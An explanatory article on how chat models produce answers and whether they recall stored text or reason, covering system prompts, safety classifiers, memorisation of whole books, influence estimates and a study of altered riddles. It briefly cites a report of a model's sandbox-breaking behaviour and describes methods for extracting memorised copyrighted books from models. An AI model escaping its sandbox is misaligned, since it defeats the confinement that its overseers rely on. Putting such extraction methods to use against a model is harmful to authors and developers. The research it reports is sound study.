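# Whether a chatbot's answers are scripted or reasoned, and why rewording a question changes them

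## How a chatbot produces an answer, and three explanations of what it is doing

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most well-known chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on a large language model, a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Developers first train the model to continue text of any sort, then train it further to answer users. The result is called a chat model. Researchers disagree about what a chat model does when it answers. It may return something it has stored, piece together a reply from patterns close to those in its training text, or work out the answer by a method that would serve equally well for questions nobody has asked before. The disagreement gets sharper when rewording a question changes the answer or gets an answer where the model had refused.

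*How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reports a poll in which 45% of respondents thought that an AI system looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a human in the background writes each reply. Only 28% picked the description closest to the engineering, that the system guesses the next words from learned patterns, and regular users did no better (27%). The database view is wrong about how the system works, though it is sometimes not far off for particular answers. Telling those two claims apart takes some knowledge of how a chatbot produces a reply.

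### From message to reply

The American company Anthropic released the chatbot Claude Fable 5.2, for example, in November 2026. When someone types a message to it, Anthropic's software puts the developer's instructions, called a system prompt, in front of the message, and the model receives both as one text.

Anthropic publishes the main system prompt for its consumer apps. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, went through the prompt for Fable 5.1, the previous version. It covers style (keep answers brief, avoid the word "genuinely"), the current date, and the month in which the model's reliable knowledge ends. One passage forbids reproducing song lyrics and requires the model, once it has declined, to keep declining narrower or reworded requests for the rest of the conversation. A refusal that persists after rewording may therefore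 come from instructions that most users never read. The published text also seems to be incomplete. When Willison asked the model about a rule he could not find there, it replied that further blocks of instructions follow the core prompt, depending on which features are switched on. Willison accepted this explanation, though it came from the model itself.

A safety classifier is a separate model that runs alongside the main model, checks requests or replies, and can block them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes how this works for cybersecurity. During every conversation, a small detector, or probe, examines the numbers inside the main model and flags whatever appears to concern hacking. Anthropic trained a second language model to assess the flagged conversations, and the two results together determine whether to block them. Because the system assesses the conversation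 and not only the user's latest message, it can also check the reply.

When Fable 5.2 blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Some messages blocked in October would presumably have gone through in November with the same wording.

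Someone who rewords a question and gets a different reply can't tell which part of the product caused the change. Anthropic sells the model behind Fable 5.2 to vetted organisations as Mythos 5.2. The blogger thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the two share an underlying model but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Fable can therefore block a request that Mythos answers, and that difference is not evidence of how the model reasons. The system prompt also affects replies. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 on its consumer site, safety instructions in the prompt improved the handling of harmful requests.

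### Tokens, training and written reasoning

The model handles text in pieces called tokens, typically a short word or part of a longer one. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Popular Science's *The logic behind AI chatbots like ChatGPT is surprisingly basic* gives the example of a chatbot that receives "How are you?" and produces "I'm" and then "good", because that is how most people on the web reply.

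Chatbots usually choose each token partly by chance. The software samples the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so likely tokens come up often and unlikely ones occasionally. Suppose the most likely token has a 90% chance at every step. The chance of drawing it ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so most ten-token replies would include at least one less likely token. Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, an early difference can change the rest of the reply. The same prompt can therefore produce different replies from an unchanged system. To find out whether rewording a question changes the answers, a tester has to run both wordings many times and compare the spread of replies, because a single reply to each proves very little.

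The probabilities come from training. During pretraining, developers feed the model an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that came next. Yoon Kim, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology researcher quoted in Popular Science, likens the model to an algorithm with "little knobs" set by the data. For Fable 5.1, the text consisted of public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, and thezvi found no meaningful change in the training summary for 5.2. After pretraining, the model has the knob settings but no library of documents to search, although the settings can store some passages well enough for the model to reproduce them.

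Post-training then turns this text-continuing model into an assistant. Anthropic employs crowd workers to choose between replies, evaluate safety and deliberately attack the model, and developers use judgements of this kind to make preferred replies more probable. They train refusals in much the same way, by making the model more likely to decline certain requests. A refusal can sound scripted even when the model generates it one token at a time, without using a stored message.

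The model turns the incoming text into probabilities through a stack of layers, each of which transforms long lists of numbers from the layer below. These numbers are the model's activations. Unlike the knobs, which are fixed after training, the activations differ with every input, which is why Anthropic's probe can use them to detect a conversation about hacking. Researchers also examine them to see how an answer takes shape before any of it appears as text.

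The model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed amount of computation for each token. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is a handicap because many problems need a search in which each step depends on the result of the last and the number of steps isn't known in advance. A single pass ends after a fixed number of layers, whether or not the search is finished. Writing helps because the model can take a partial result back in as input and continue from there. The paper cites a mathematical result showing that an idealised model that writes a given number of steps can imitate any computation of that many steps.

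A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its final answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* traces the practice to 2022, when users got better answers to simple logic and maths problems by including worked examples in their prompts or just asking the model to think step by step. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. Developers train these language models, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding attempts that succeed), to write a chain of thought without being asked. Fable 5.2 always writes one, and users cannot turn this off, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

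How much the written steps help depends on the problem. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, cut the chain of thought short at various points and made the model answer immediately. With no written steps, the largest model they tested still got about a fifth of a set of school maths problems right at the first attempt in languages such as English and French. On competition mathematics, correct early answers mostly disappeared. Whether the written steps accurately describe the computation that produces the answer is a separate and disputed question.

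### Stored answers, approximate retrieval or general procedures

The simplest explanation is that the model has a stored answer to the question, or to one very like it, and returns that answer. The answer may be scripted, meaning that a person wrote it in advance and a rule selects it, as in the 1960s program ELIZA. It may also be memorised, meaning that the model reproduces a particular passage or answer from its training data. Nwadike and colleagues expect memorisation to survive only small changes of wording.

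This explanation is stronger than its critics tend to allow. When a model is trained on a large part of the internet, its training data includes a great many textbook exercises, some of them repeated hundreds of times. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, compares this to job interviewers asking why manhole covers are round. The question may have tested a candidate's analytical ability the first time anyone asked it, but now it mostly shows who has studied lists of interview questions.

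Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks a language model produces answers by recombining patterns close to those seen in training, rather than mainly by retrieving stored text. He calls this approximate retrieval. Unlike a database, which returns exactly what someone put into it, a model reconstructs its reply "word by word" from probabilities, and cannot guarantee a complete copy even of an answer that was in its training text. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors had put forward a related idea in 2021, when they coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" for systems that string together bits of language by probability and without reference to meaning. For some years the phrase served as shorthand for the sceptical side. Kambhampati focuses less on meaning and more on performance. On his account, answers should be good for questions close to the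 training examples and get worse for questions further from them. In an interview with Quanta Magazine he placed the process "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though nearer to pattern matching.

His evidence includes a renaming experiment. Kambhampati's group gave GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, problems from Blocks World, a standard puzzle about restacking blocks into a required arrangement, and about 30% of its plans were correct. The researchers then disguised the names of the objects and actions without changing the logic of the problems. GPT-4's performance collapsed, while ordinary planning software, which works on the logic and ignores the names, solved them without difficulty. The new names should not have affected a system that was following a planning procedure. But people also rely on meaningful names and might well do worse at a puzzle without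 them, and nobody would conclude that they cannot plan. The experiment is good evidence about GPT-4, but because that model is several generations old, the result is rather weak evidence about Fable 5.2.

The remaining explanation is that the model applies general procedures, methods that give right answers across a type of problem, including problems unlike the training examples. The best short argument for it is roughly that training rewards whatever computation most often gets the next token or the final answer right. No set of examples could cover every case in arithmetic or proof, so on this argument the computation that does best over the long run is the procedure itself. Kim made a related point to Popular Science, that predicting the next word sounds simple but doing it well takes sophisticated knowledge of language and the world.

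Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI goes further and likens a model's reasoning to a human's. In May 2026, after one of the company's reasoning models solved a famous open problem in mathematics, Quanta Magazine asked him whether the proof had relied on outside help, such as proof-checking software. He answered that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and that humans do not use such software when they reason. Bubeck has an obvious interest in the matter, and OpenAI released the chain of thought as a rewritten summary, which two experts prepared with the help of another model. His remark also combines two separate claims, that the model follows a general procedure and that this procedure resembles human reasoning. A model could follow a general procedure unlike anything in a human head, as a pocket calculator does. Success on new problems therefore supports the first claim much more than the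 second.

### The paraphrase test and the altered-question test

All three explanations allow for correct answers, so a correct answer alone cannot show which explanation is right. The useful evidence comes from changing the question. For example, a model might well have been trained on the question "A shop sells 3 boxes of 4 pens. How many pens does it sell?", to which the answer is 12.

A paraphrase test rewords a question without changing its meaning, so the right answer stays the same. For example, the tester could reword the sum as "Each box holds four pens, and a customer buys three boxes. How many pens is that?", and the answer would still be 12. An altered-question test changes a few words so that the question has a different meaning and a different right answer. If the tester changes only the 4 in the original sum to a 5, the right answer is 15, and a model that still gives 12 has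 probably answered the version it encountered before.

| Explanation | Paraphrase | Altered question | New kind of problem | Inspection of the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Fails once the wording moves far from the stored version | The old answer comes back (12) | No answer to return, so the reply is wrong or beside the point | A direct route from the familiar wording to the answer, with no working in between |
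| Approximate retrieval | Mostly right, less so as the wording gets stranger | Right where similar questions are plentiful, wrong where one version is famous | Accuracy falls with distance from the training examples | Many overlapping associations that suit familiar cases |
| General procedures | Same answer | New right answer (15) | Right, apart from slips and limits of length | Intermediate results on which the answer depends |

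The predictions are less distinct than they look in the table. Paraphrasing a question does little to distinguish approximate retrieval from general procedures, because learned associations can survive rewording. Nwadike and colleagues use the term "comprehension" for associations between pieces of text that hold up under paraphrase and need no step-by-step search. Changing 4 to 5 doesn't help much either with such an easy sum, since the training text contains many examples of three times five. A script may also pass a paraphrase test if its rule matches a keyword that the paraphrase keeps. The last two columns distinguish the explanations better, but a tester needs to know what was in the training data to call a problem new, and companies seldom publish that.

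Inspecting a model's internals has pitfalls too. Liu and colleagues tracked how highly their models ranked the correct answer at each successive layer, and found similarly shaped curves in all eleven languages they tried. But the correct answer would rise in rank whether the model was calculating it or recalling it. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to find the intermediate results and show that changing them changes the answer.

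Liu and colleagues also ran both tests on the sort of sum used in the example. They took three small open reasoning models and kept only the school problems that a model had got right, in at least one of ten tries, without writing any reasoning. The model might simply have known the answers to these problems. Working in English, the largest model got 81% of the paraphrased problems right without written reasoning and 99% with it. After a single number was changed, it still gave the old answer on 32% of the problems without written reasoning and 20% with it.

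The second pair of figures would be near 100% if the models only retrieved stored answers, and near zero if they reliably applied a general procedure. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models partly memorise but largely recompute. The first part seems right, but the second may be slightly overstated. They counted how often the old answer came back, not how often the model found the new one, so a model that gave a third, wrong number would not have been counted as memorising. The figures may also overstate memorisation, because about 10% of the altered problems turned out to have the same answer as before, which could account for around half of the 20%. The scoring also gave each model ten tries per problem, which inflates both the paraphrase results and the signs of memory. All the models tested were far smaller than the ones behind commercial chatbots.

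Still, we would expect intermediate figures like these if no single explanation covers every answer. With the same parameters, a chat model can recite a famous poem from memory, finish a routine sum by association and work through an unfamiliar proof step by step. Nwadike and colleagues point out that even the same problem can change category. A model that has seen 3 school maths questions of a certain type may have to reason about the fourth, but after seeing 10,000 it can treat the next as a pattern to complete. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a given model reasons on a given kind of problem than whether a whole system reasons.

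For similar reasons, sensitivity to wording does not by itself show that a chatbot is following a script. A new wording gives the model different tokens and therefore different probabilities at every later step, so on Kambhampati's account we should expect some change in the answers. A model with a sound procedure may also misread an awkward sentence, as people do. Or the answer may have changed because random sampling picked different tokens or a classifier intervened.

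If anything, a scripted answer would stay the same. Willison found an example of this with Fable 5.1, whose system prompt contains a sample exchange about a parent who wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. In the sample reply, the chatbot recognises the video-game character Sonic, declines to draw him and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison typed in the parent's request, he got the sample reply back almost word for word, including the axolotl. The model had reproduced the text from its prompt; no rule had selected it from a table. The model also added a picture of its own and asked whether he would like the boy's name on the banner.

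## What stored answers can explain, from ELIZA to memorised books

The first chatbots followed scripts. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described his program ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist who turns the patient's remarks into questions. Weizenbaum wrote all the rules himself, so anyone who reads them can trace how the program produces a reply and predict how rewording a remark will change it.

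### One sentence through ELIZA

Suppose a user types "You are very helpful". ELIZA scans the sentence for keywords in its script and picks the one with the highest rank. It swaps first- and second-person pronouns, which gives "I are very helpful", then tries the keyword's patterns until one fits. Here, the matching pattern is "I are" with anything before or after it, which splits the sentence into four pieces: nothing, "I", "are" and "very helpful". A template then adds the fourth piece to "What makes you think I am", producing the reply "What makes you think I am very helpful?" If a message contains no keyword, ELIZA gives a stock reply such as "Please go on" or returns to something the user typed earlier.

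If the user types "You have been a great help" instead, the meaning hardly changes, but the words "I are" never appear, so that template no longer applies and the reply has to come from another rule. "You are very rude" means something quite different but gets the same question back with one word changed. The new reply looks apt, though the program has only copied the user's words into a gap. Some rules don't copy anything. In DOCTOR, "alike" and "same" both lead to "In what way?", so a complaint that men are all alike and a remark that two parcels weigh the same could get identical replies.

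FRED, which Robby Garner wrote in the 1990s, was simpler. It looked up what the user had typed in a database of whole statements and returned the response stored with the match. In Mishra's poll, 45% of people believed something close to this about AI in general. With a strict lookup, a paraphrase has no match unless someone has entered it. A question whose meaning has been changed also has no match, or gets the old answer if the matching is loose. The only way to fix either problem is to write another entry.

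### A table of every conversation

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible turn in a conversation of limited length. The number of such conversations is finite, so programmers could in principle write all the replies in advance. The machine would only have to look up the conversation so far and send the next line. It would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block thought it obvious that such a machine would not be intelligent. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had raised much the same objection to the Turing test in 1956.

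Block concluded that some internal structures don't produce intelligence, so we have to know how a system arrives at its replies as well as what they are. He did not claim that intelligence needs one particular structure. Rewording questions would not reveal that his system's answers come from a table, because the table has an entry for every wording and would pass every paraphrase and altered-question test.

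Block only needs the table to be possible in principle, so it seems weak to object that a machine nobody can build tells us little about the machines people do build. But the fact that nobody can build it is a good reason to doubt that any real chatbot works this way, and some rough arithmetic shows how strong that reason is.

If ten different words would make sense at each position in a 20-word question, there are 10^20 possible questions of that length. A table storing a 1,000-byte answer to each, about a longish paragraph, would take up 10^23 bytes. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at two bytes each takes up 2 × 10^12 bytes. The table would be 50 billion times the size of the model, even without answers to follow-up questions or questions of other lengths.

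Ten choices per word is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. The model has room for 2 billion answers of this length, and even three choices per word would give more 20-word questions than that. Letting paraphrases share an answer doesn't help enough either. If every question had a million wordings, there would still be 10^14 different answers, 50,000 times more than fit. The system would also need to recognise that a million wordings mean the same thing, which is a large part of the ability in dispute.

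So a chatbot is not a literal table, but it could still store answers to the most common questions, since 2 billion slots would cover a great many of them. It could also store compressed patterns. ELIZA's "I are" template takes a few dozen bytes and handles more sentences than anyone could list. A large model may contain a huge number of much subtler patterns, and we cannot tell from this calculation whether they amount to approximate retrieval or to general procedures.

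### Whole books in the parameters

The strongest evidence that models store text comes from books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with public parameters on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers have used for training. It counted a 50-token stretch of a book as memorised if a model, given the passage before it, had at least a 0.1% probability of continuing with exactly those tokens. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because to reach it a model has to give the right token a probability of about 87% on average across all 50.

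Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024, has memorised passages that cover about 96.3% of the first Harry Potter book and 49.1% of *The Alchemist*. It has also memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. In a separate experiment, the model produced a copy of the Harry Potter book that scored 0.992 for similarity, where 1 is a perfect match.

Models have memorised much less of most books. *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta over its training data, stays below 0.4% in every model. The rate for Llama 3.1 70B is about 0.6% over randomly chosen passages from Books3. Other models of similar size also hold far less of *The Alchemist*: 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B.

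Memory is the only plausible explanation for the Harry Potter result, because being good at English isn't enough for Llama to predict the next 50 tokens of a book it hasn't seen. Cooper and colleagues tested this with books published in 2025, after Llama's training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations, nothing came near the threshold. For one novel, the most likely of about 62,000 passages had a probability of around one in 10 quadrillion.

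Commercial models have memorised books as well. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, all models from 2025. The settings differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them by how much they have stored. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven books in copyright, recovered 10% or less.

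The same argument is going on in the courts, where authors describe language models as copying machines and the companies describe them as collections of statistical correlations. Cooper and colleagues think both sides oversimplify, and their figures show that a model can contain one book almost word for word and next to nothing of another that was also in its training data. Popularity seems to matter, probably because copies and excerpts of a famous book are all over the web, but nobody fully understands why models memorise some texts and not others. Models presumably memorise much-repeated exercises and riddles too, and researchers can test this for a famous riddle by giving a model the opening words and seeing whether it completes the rest.

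### How much room there is

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that a model can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on strings of random tokens. A random string contains no pattern to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting it by remembering it. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, and since 2,048 is 2^11, each token carries 11 bits and each string 704. For N strings, then,

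memorised bits = 704 × N − bits still needed to write the strings down with the model's help.

The total rose as the researchers added strings, then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 strings.

At that rate, a model the size of Llama 3.1 70B could hold about 31 gigabytes, or some 60,000 novels as plain text. A few famous novels would take up little of that space, but the model could not come close to holding its whole training set. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves roughly 1/500 of a bit of storage per token. These estimates are reliable only to an order of magnitude, because they extrapolate from tiny models and random strings to real text and models thousands of times larger.

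Other estimates differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier work, with the low end coming from an experiment on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar test with random labels and got only about 0.8 bits. The estimate apparently depends on what the model has to store and how researchers train it. But these estimates differ by about a factor of five, while the literal table was too big by a factor of 50 billion.

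Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary text, which does contain patterns. The models memorised individual passages until they ran out of room. When trained on still more text, they retained less of each passage and got better at predicting text they had never seen. One explanation Morris and colleagues mention is that a model that can't store every passage separately has to share information between them, and that this sharing produces general patterns.

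Models can reproduce some training text because it is predictable, so counting matches alone overstates memory. In the same experiments, models trained on the largest datasets, from which the researchers had removed duplicates, reproduced passages from training hardly more often than passages they had never encountered. Computer code is especially predictable. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model completed 1.6% of Python functions from its training data almost word for word, but a reference model with less exposure to that data completed 1.2%. By the study's stricter test, which counts a function only if the reference model fails to reproduce it, the first model had memorised 0.5%.

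### Matching a reply against the training text

It is easy to check a reply against a book, because anyone can get a copy. To find out whether an ordinary answer was stored, we would need the whole training set. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American research institute, is one of the few developers to publish the full training data for its models, called OLMo. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace, a tool that compares a reply with all of that data, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, in around four and a half seconds.

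The researchers indexed every position in the training data beforehand and sorted the positions in dictionary order by the text that follows each one. To find the longest match for a stretch of the reply, the tool locates where that stretch would fall in the order and checks the entries on either side, one of which must be the closest match. It repeats this from every starting point in the reply, keeps the matches that are longest and contain the least common words, and displays up to ten source documents for each.

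For example, an OLMo model generated the statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool found those words in several training documents. Another model correctly solved a combinatorics problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. One line of its working, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, appeared word for word in the post-training data. That calculation is standard, so the match doesn't show that the model had stored the solution. A student working out a new problem also uses multiplication tables learnt by heart. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating a matched document as the cause of an answer.

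Exact matching can also miss memorised text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks the match, and on snippets longer than about 15 tokens the tool was much worse than a rival method at finding the true source. A stored answer that came back with a few words changed would be missed in the same way.

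That limits what we can conclude from a low match rate. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a model's answers to moral questions in several languages and found little copied text in any language. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in its decision. This is limited evidence against memorised verdicts, because a verdict is presumably only a few words long and OLMoTrace would miss a reworded one.

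Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*, tested whether a model's reasoning follows common word sequences from its training text, a looser form of memorisation than copying. At each token of OLMo 2's written reasoning, they took the 20 most likely candidates and compared the model's ranking with how often each candidate follows the same preceding words in the training text. If the two rankings agree closely, the model's choice may depend more on those frequencies than on the problem. For example, when asked how often the fruit "pitanga" occurs on a list, the model wrongly wrote that it was "appearing 5 times", and "appearing 5" is a common sequence in the training text. Such associations with the immediately preceding words were the main influence on up to 67% of the wrong tokens.

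When the researchers replaced familiar inputs with rare ones, accuracy on school maths problems fell from 82.0% to 25.6%. Kambhampati's account predicts such a fall. But some of the rare versions had longer numbers, decimals or binary notation, which are harder for people too, so we can't attribute the whole drop to missing memories.

### Which documents an answer depends on

To show that a document contributed to an answer, the researchers would have to delete it, train the model again and see whether the answer became less likely. Doing this for every document is out of the question. Influence estimates approximate the result without retraining. During training, each document pushes the parameters in some direction. For any given reply, there is also a direction in which the parameters would have to move to make it more likely. A document gets a high score if its push goes that way. In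 symbols,

influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

Here θ stands for the parameters, L(x, θ) for the model's error on document x, and f(θ) for the logarithm of the reply's probability. The symbol ∇ gives the direction of steepest increase. H describes how sharply the error curves as the parameters change, and its inverse adjusts the score because the same push affects some parameters much more than others. H is far too big to compute for a large model, so researchers have to approximate it as well.

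In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method to compare reasoning with recall. They took two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and asked each 40 factual questions and 40 easy maths questions. Then they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | Maths questions with the answer in the top 500 documents |
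|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The influential documents for the maths questions often showed how to do the calculation. For questions about the slope of a line, they included a JavaScript function that calculates it and an exercise with the formula (y2 − y1)/(x2 − x1). Documents like these were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to others with different numbers. There was mostly no such overlap for factual questions. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models answer maths questions by applying procedures learnt from documents that contain similar reasoning, rather than by retrieving the answers.

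One good objection is that the 5 million documents were only a sample of the training text, so the answers might have been in documents outside it. The researchers reply that the sample did contain steps of the working for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents that ranked low, but they found a complete answer for only one. I think a bigger problem is that a sum like 7 − 4 = 3 is so common that no single document would have much influence on it even if the model had memorised it. The slope results are harder to dismiss, because there a document's influence was tied to the method rather than the particular numbers. Control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly did not show this pattern.

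*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) reached a similar result with a simpler method. It measured how closely a model's output probabilities follow the frequency of related phrases in the training text. The link was strongest for factual questions and weaker for translation and reasoning. As models got larger, the link strengthened only for factual questions.

Ruis and colleagues also left out post-training. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence estimates to the fine-tuning stage and found that hard maths examples and easy code examples helped with reasoning in both subjects. A stored answer to a maths problem seems unlikely to help with a programming task, so this too suggests that the models learn something more general.

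All of this assumes that influence estimates find the right documents. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested that assumption by retraining models. They removed every sentence with a certain grammatical feature, or every sentence linked to a certain fact, and trained one model with those sentences and one without. They confirmed that only the first model had learnt the feature or fact, then checked whether the estimates picked out the removed sentences. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the feature or fact. The proportion that did varied with the method, the size of the model and the feature or fact being learnt.

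This test doesn't refute Ruis and colleagues, because its models were much smaller than Cohere's, but it does suggest caution about their table. If the method sometimes misses the document from which a model learned a fact, it may also miss the one from which it learned a sum. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which an ordinary keyword search found the documents that state a fact better than an influence method did.

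*MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports a removal test for arithmetic as well, in which models with only 86 million parameters depended heavily on worked examples and only slightly on basic number facts. The experimenters trained one model on web text and another on code, then gave both the same maths material. They went back to the point before each model had learnt the sums and continued the training with one kind of material missing. Without worked examples, both models scored 0 out of 200. Without basic number facts, the web model scored 113 and the code model 153.5, compared with 129.5 and 160.5 when the experimenters removed material at random.

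Removing verbal descriptions of the procedure did no more harm than random removal, so these models seem to have learnt from worked sums rather than explanations. Early training on code helped a lot. After the full maths training, the code model got 130 out of 200 and the web model got 26, which fits Ruis and colleagues' finding that code is unusually influential for maths questions. But the experiment covers only one artificial kind of arithmetic. It also can't distinguish approximate retrieval from a general procedure, because a model would need worked examples to learn either.

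## Familiar riddles and sums with one detail changed

A model may well have stored famous riddles as well as famous books, and most copies of a riddle on the web include the answer. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The explanation is that his horse is called Sunday. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain, but a model that has stored the original riddle may still mention the horse.

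In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the trick no longer applied. They gave each version to nine chat models ten times, which produced 5,400 responses. Each request contained one riddle and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also recruited 100 adults at Princeton University, who each answered six riddles on paper, three original and three altered.

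The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while people got 50.5% of the real riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones. When a model got an altered riddle wrong, 90.8% of the time it had answered as if there were a trick. When people got a real riddle wrong, they had taken it at face value 57.6% of the time.

### Did the models know the riddles already?

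To check for memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. They chose 40% after a pilot, because the first 20% was often too short to identify the riddle and the first 60% left little but a stock ending, such as "How is that possible?", which a model could guess. All nine models completed a riddle about an echo, which speaks without a mouth and hears without ears, almost perfectly. None of the models could complete certain other riddles.

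| | Riddles completed almost word for word | Real riddles right | Altered riddles right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
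| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| People | not tested | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The more closely a model's completion of a riddle matched the original text, the more likely the model was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. We would expect this if models gave the stored answer whether or not it still applied. The effect was moderate. Suppose a model had a 50% chance of solving each version. If its completion were one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) closer to the original text, its chances would be about 59% for the original and 43% for the altered version, by the study's estimates.

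Memory for the exact wording is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Qwen3.5 completed only one riddle in 30 almost word for word yet still got half of the altered ones wrong. It closely paraphrased many riddles, so it may have learnt roughly how they go and what the answers are. Or it may have learnt only that questions which sound like these have clever answers. Either would fit approximate retrieval better than recall of a stored text. We could separate the two by counting how often the wrong answer was the answer to the original riddle, but the scoring only recorded whether the reply relied on a trick.

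Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception to the pattern. It completed 13 of the 30 riddles almost word for word, the same number as Claude Opus 4.6. But Opus had the lowest score on the altered riddles, 34.6%, while Gemini scored 86.0%, higher than people did and almost 30 points ahead of the next model. Gemini looked for a trick in only about 3% of its replies to altered riddles, compared with between 36% and 78% for the other models. Without Gemini, the models' average on altered riddles would be about 46%. Evidently a model can memorize a riddle and still detect a change to it.

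Gemini's ten-point drop amounts to three riddles out of 30. Fascendini and colleagues found it statistically significant, but in a set that small, a few awkward riddles could produce it.

### Was it a fair test?

Some of the altered riddles are awkward. One asks what has keys and can open locks, and the expected answer is a locksmith or anyone else with keys. Nobody would ask this seriously, so it's reasonable to suspect a catch. Another asks how a man who arrived on Sunday and stayed one night could have left on Monday. The wording implies a puzzle, and a helpful listener might look for one.

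The scoring partly allows for this. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only one answer per riddle, but found that other answers to some riddles made sense. Their main figures count these as correct, so an answer that the cowboy's horse was called Sunday and that he left on a Monday would still get the mark. The gap between the models' scores on real and altered riddles was wider under the original, stricter scoring. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the responses, but its marks closely matched a human marker's on a sample of 240.

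Fascendini and colleagues also consider whether looking for a trick is rational, since nearly every question of this form in the training text may have a trick answer. They reply that the label doesn't matter, because either way the models aren't checking whether the question needs a trick. That seems right for the eight models that kept making this mistake. It also shows how close a sensible expectation can be to approximate retrieval. The expectation comes from similar past questions, and it fails when the new question differs in a detail that matters.

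People mostly coped with the same odd wording, so ambiguity can't be the main reason for the models' errors. But the comparison favors people, because each person answered a mix of real and altered riddles, while the models were given each riddle on its own. Someone who has just seen a question with a plain answer will be readier for another.

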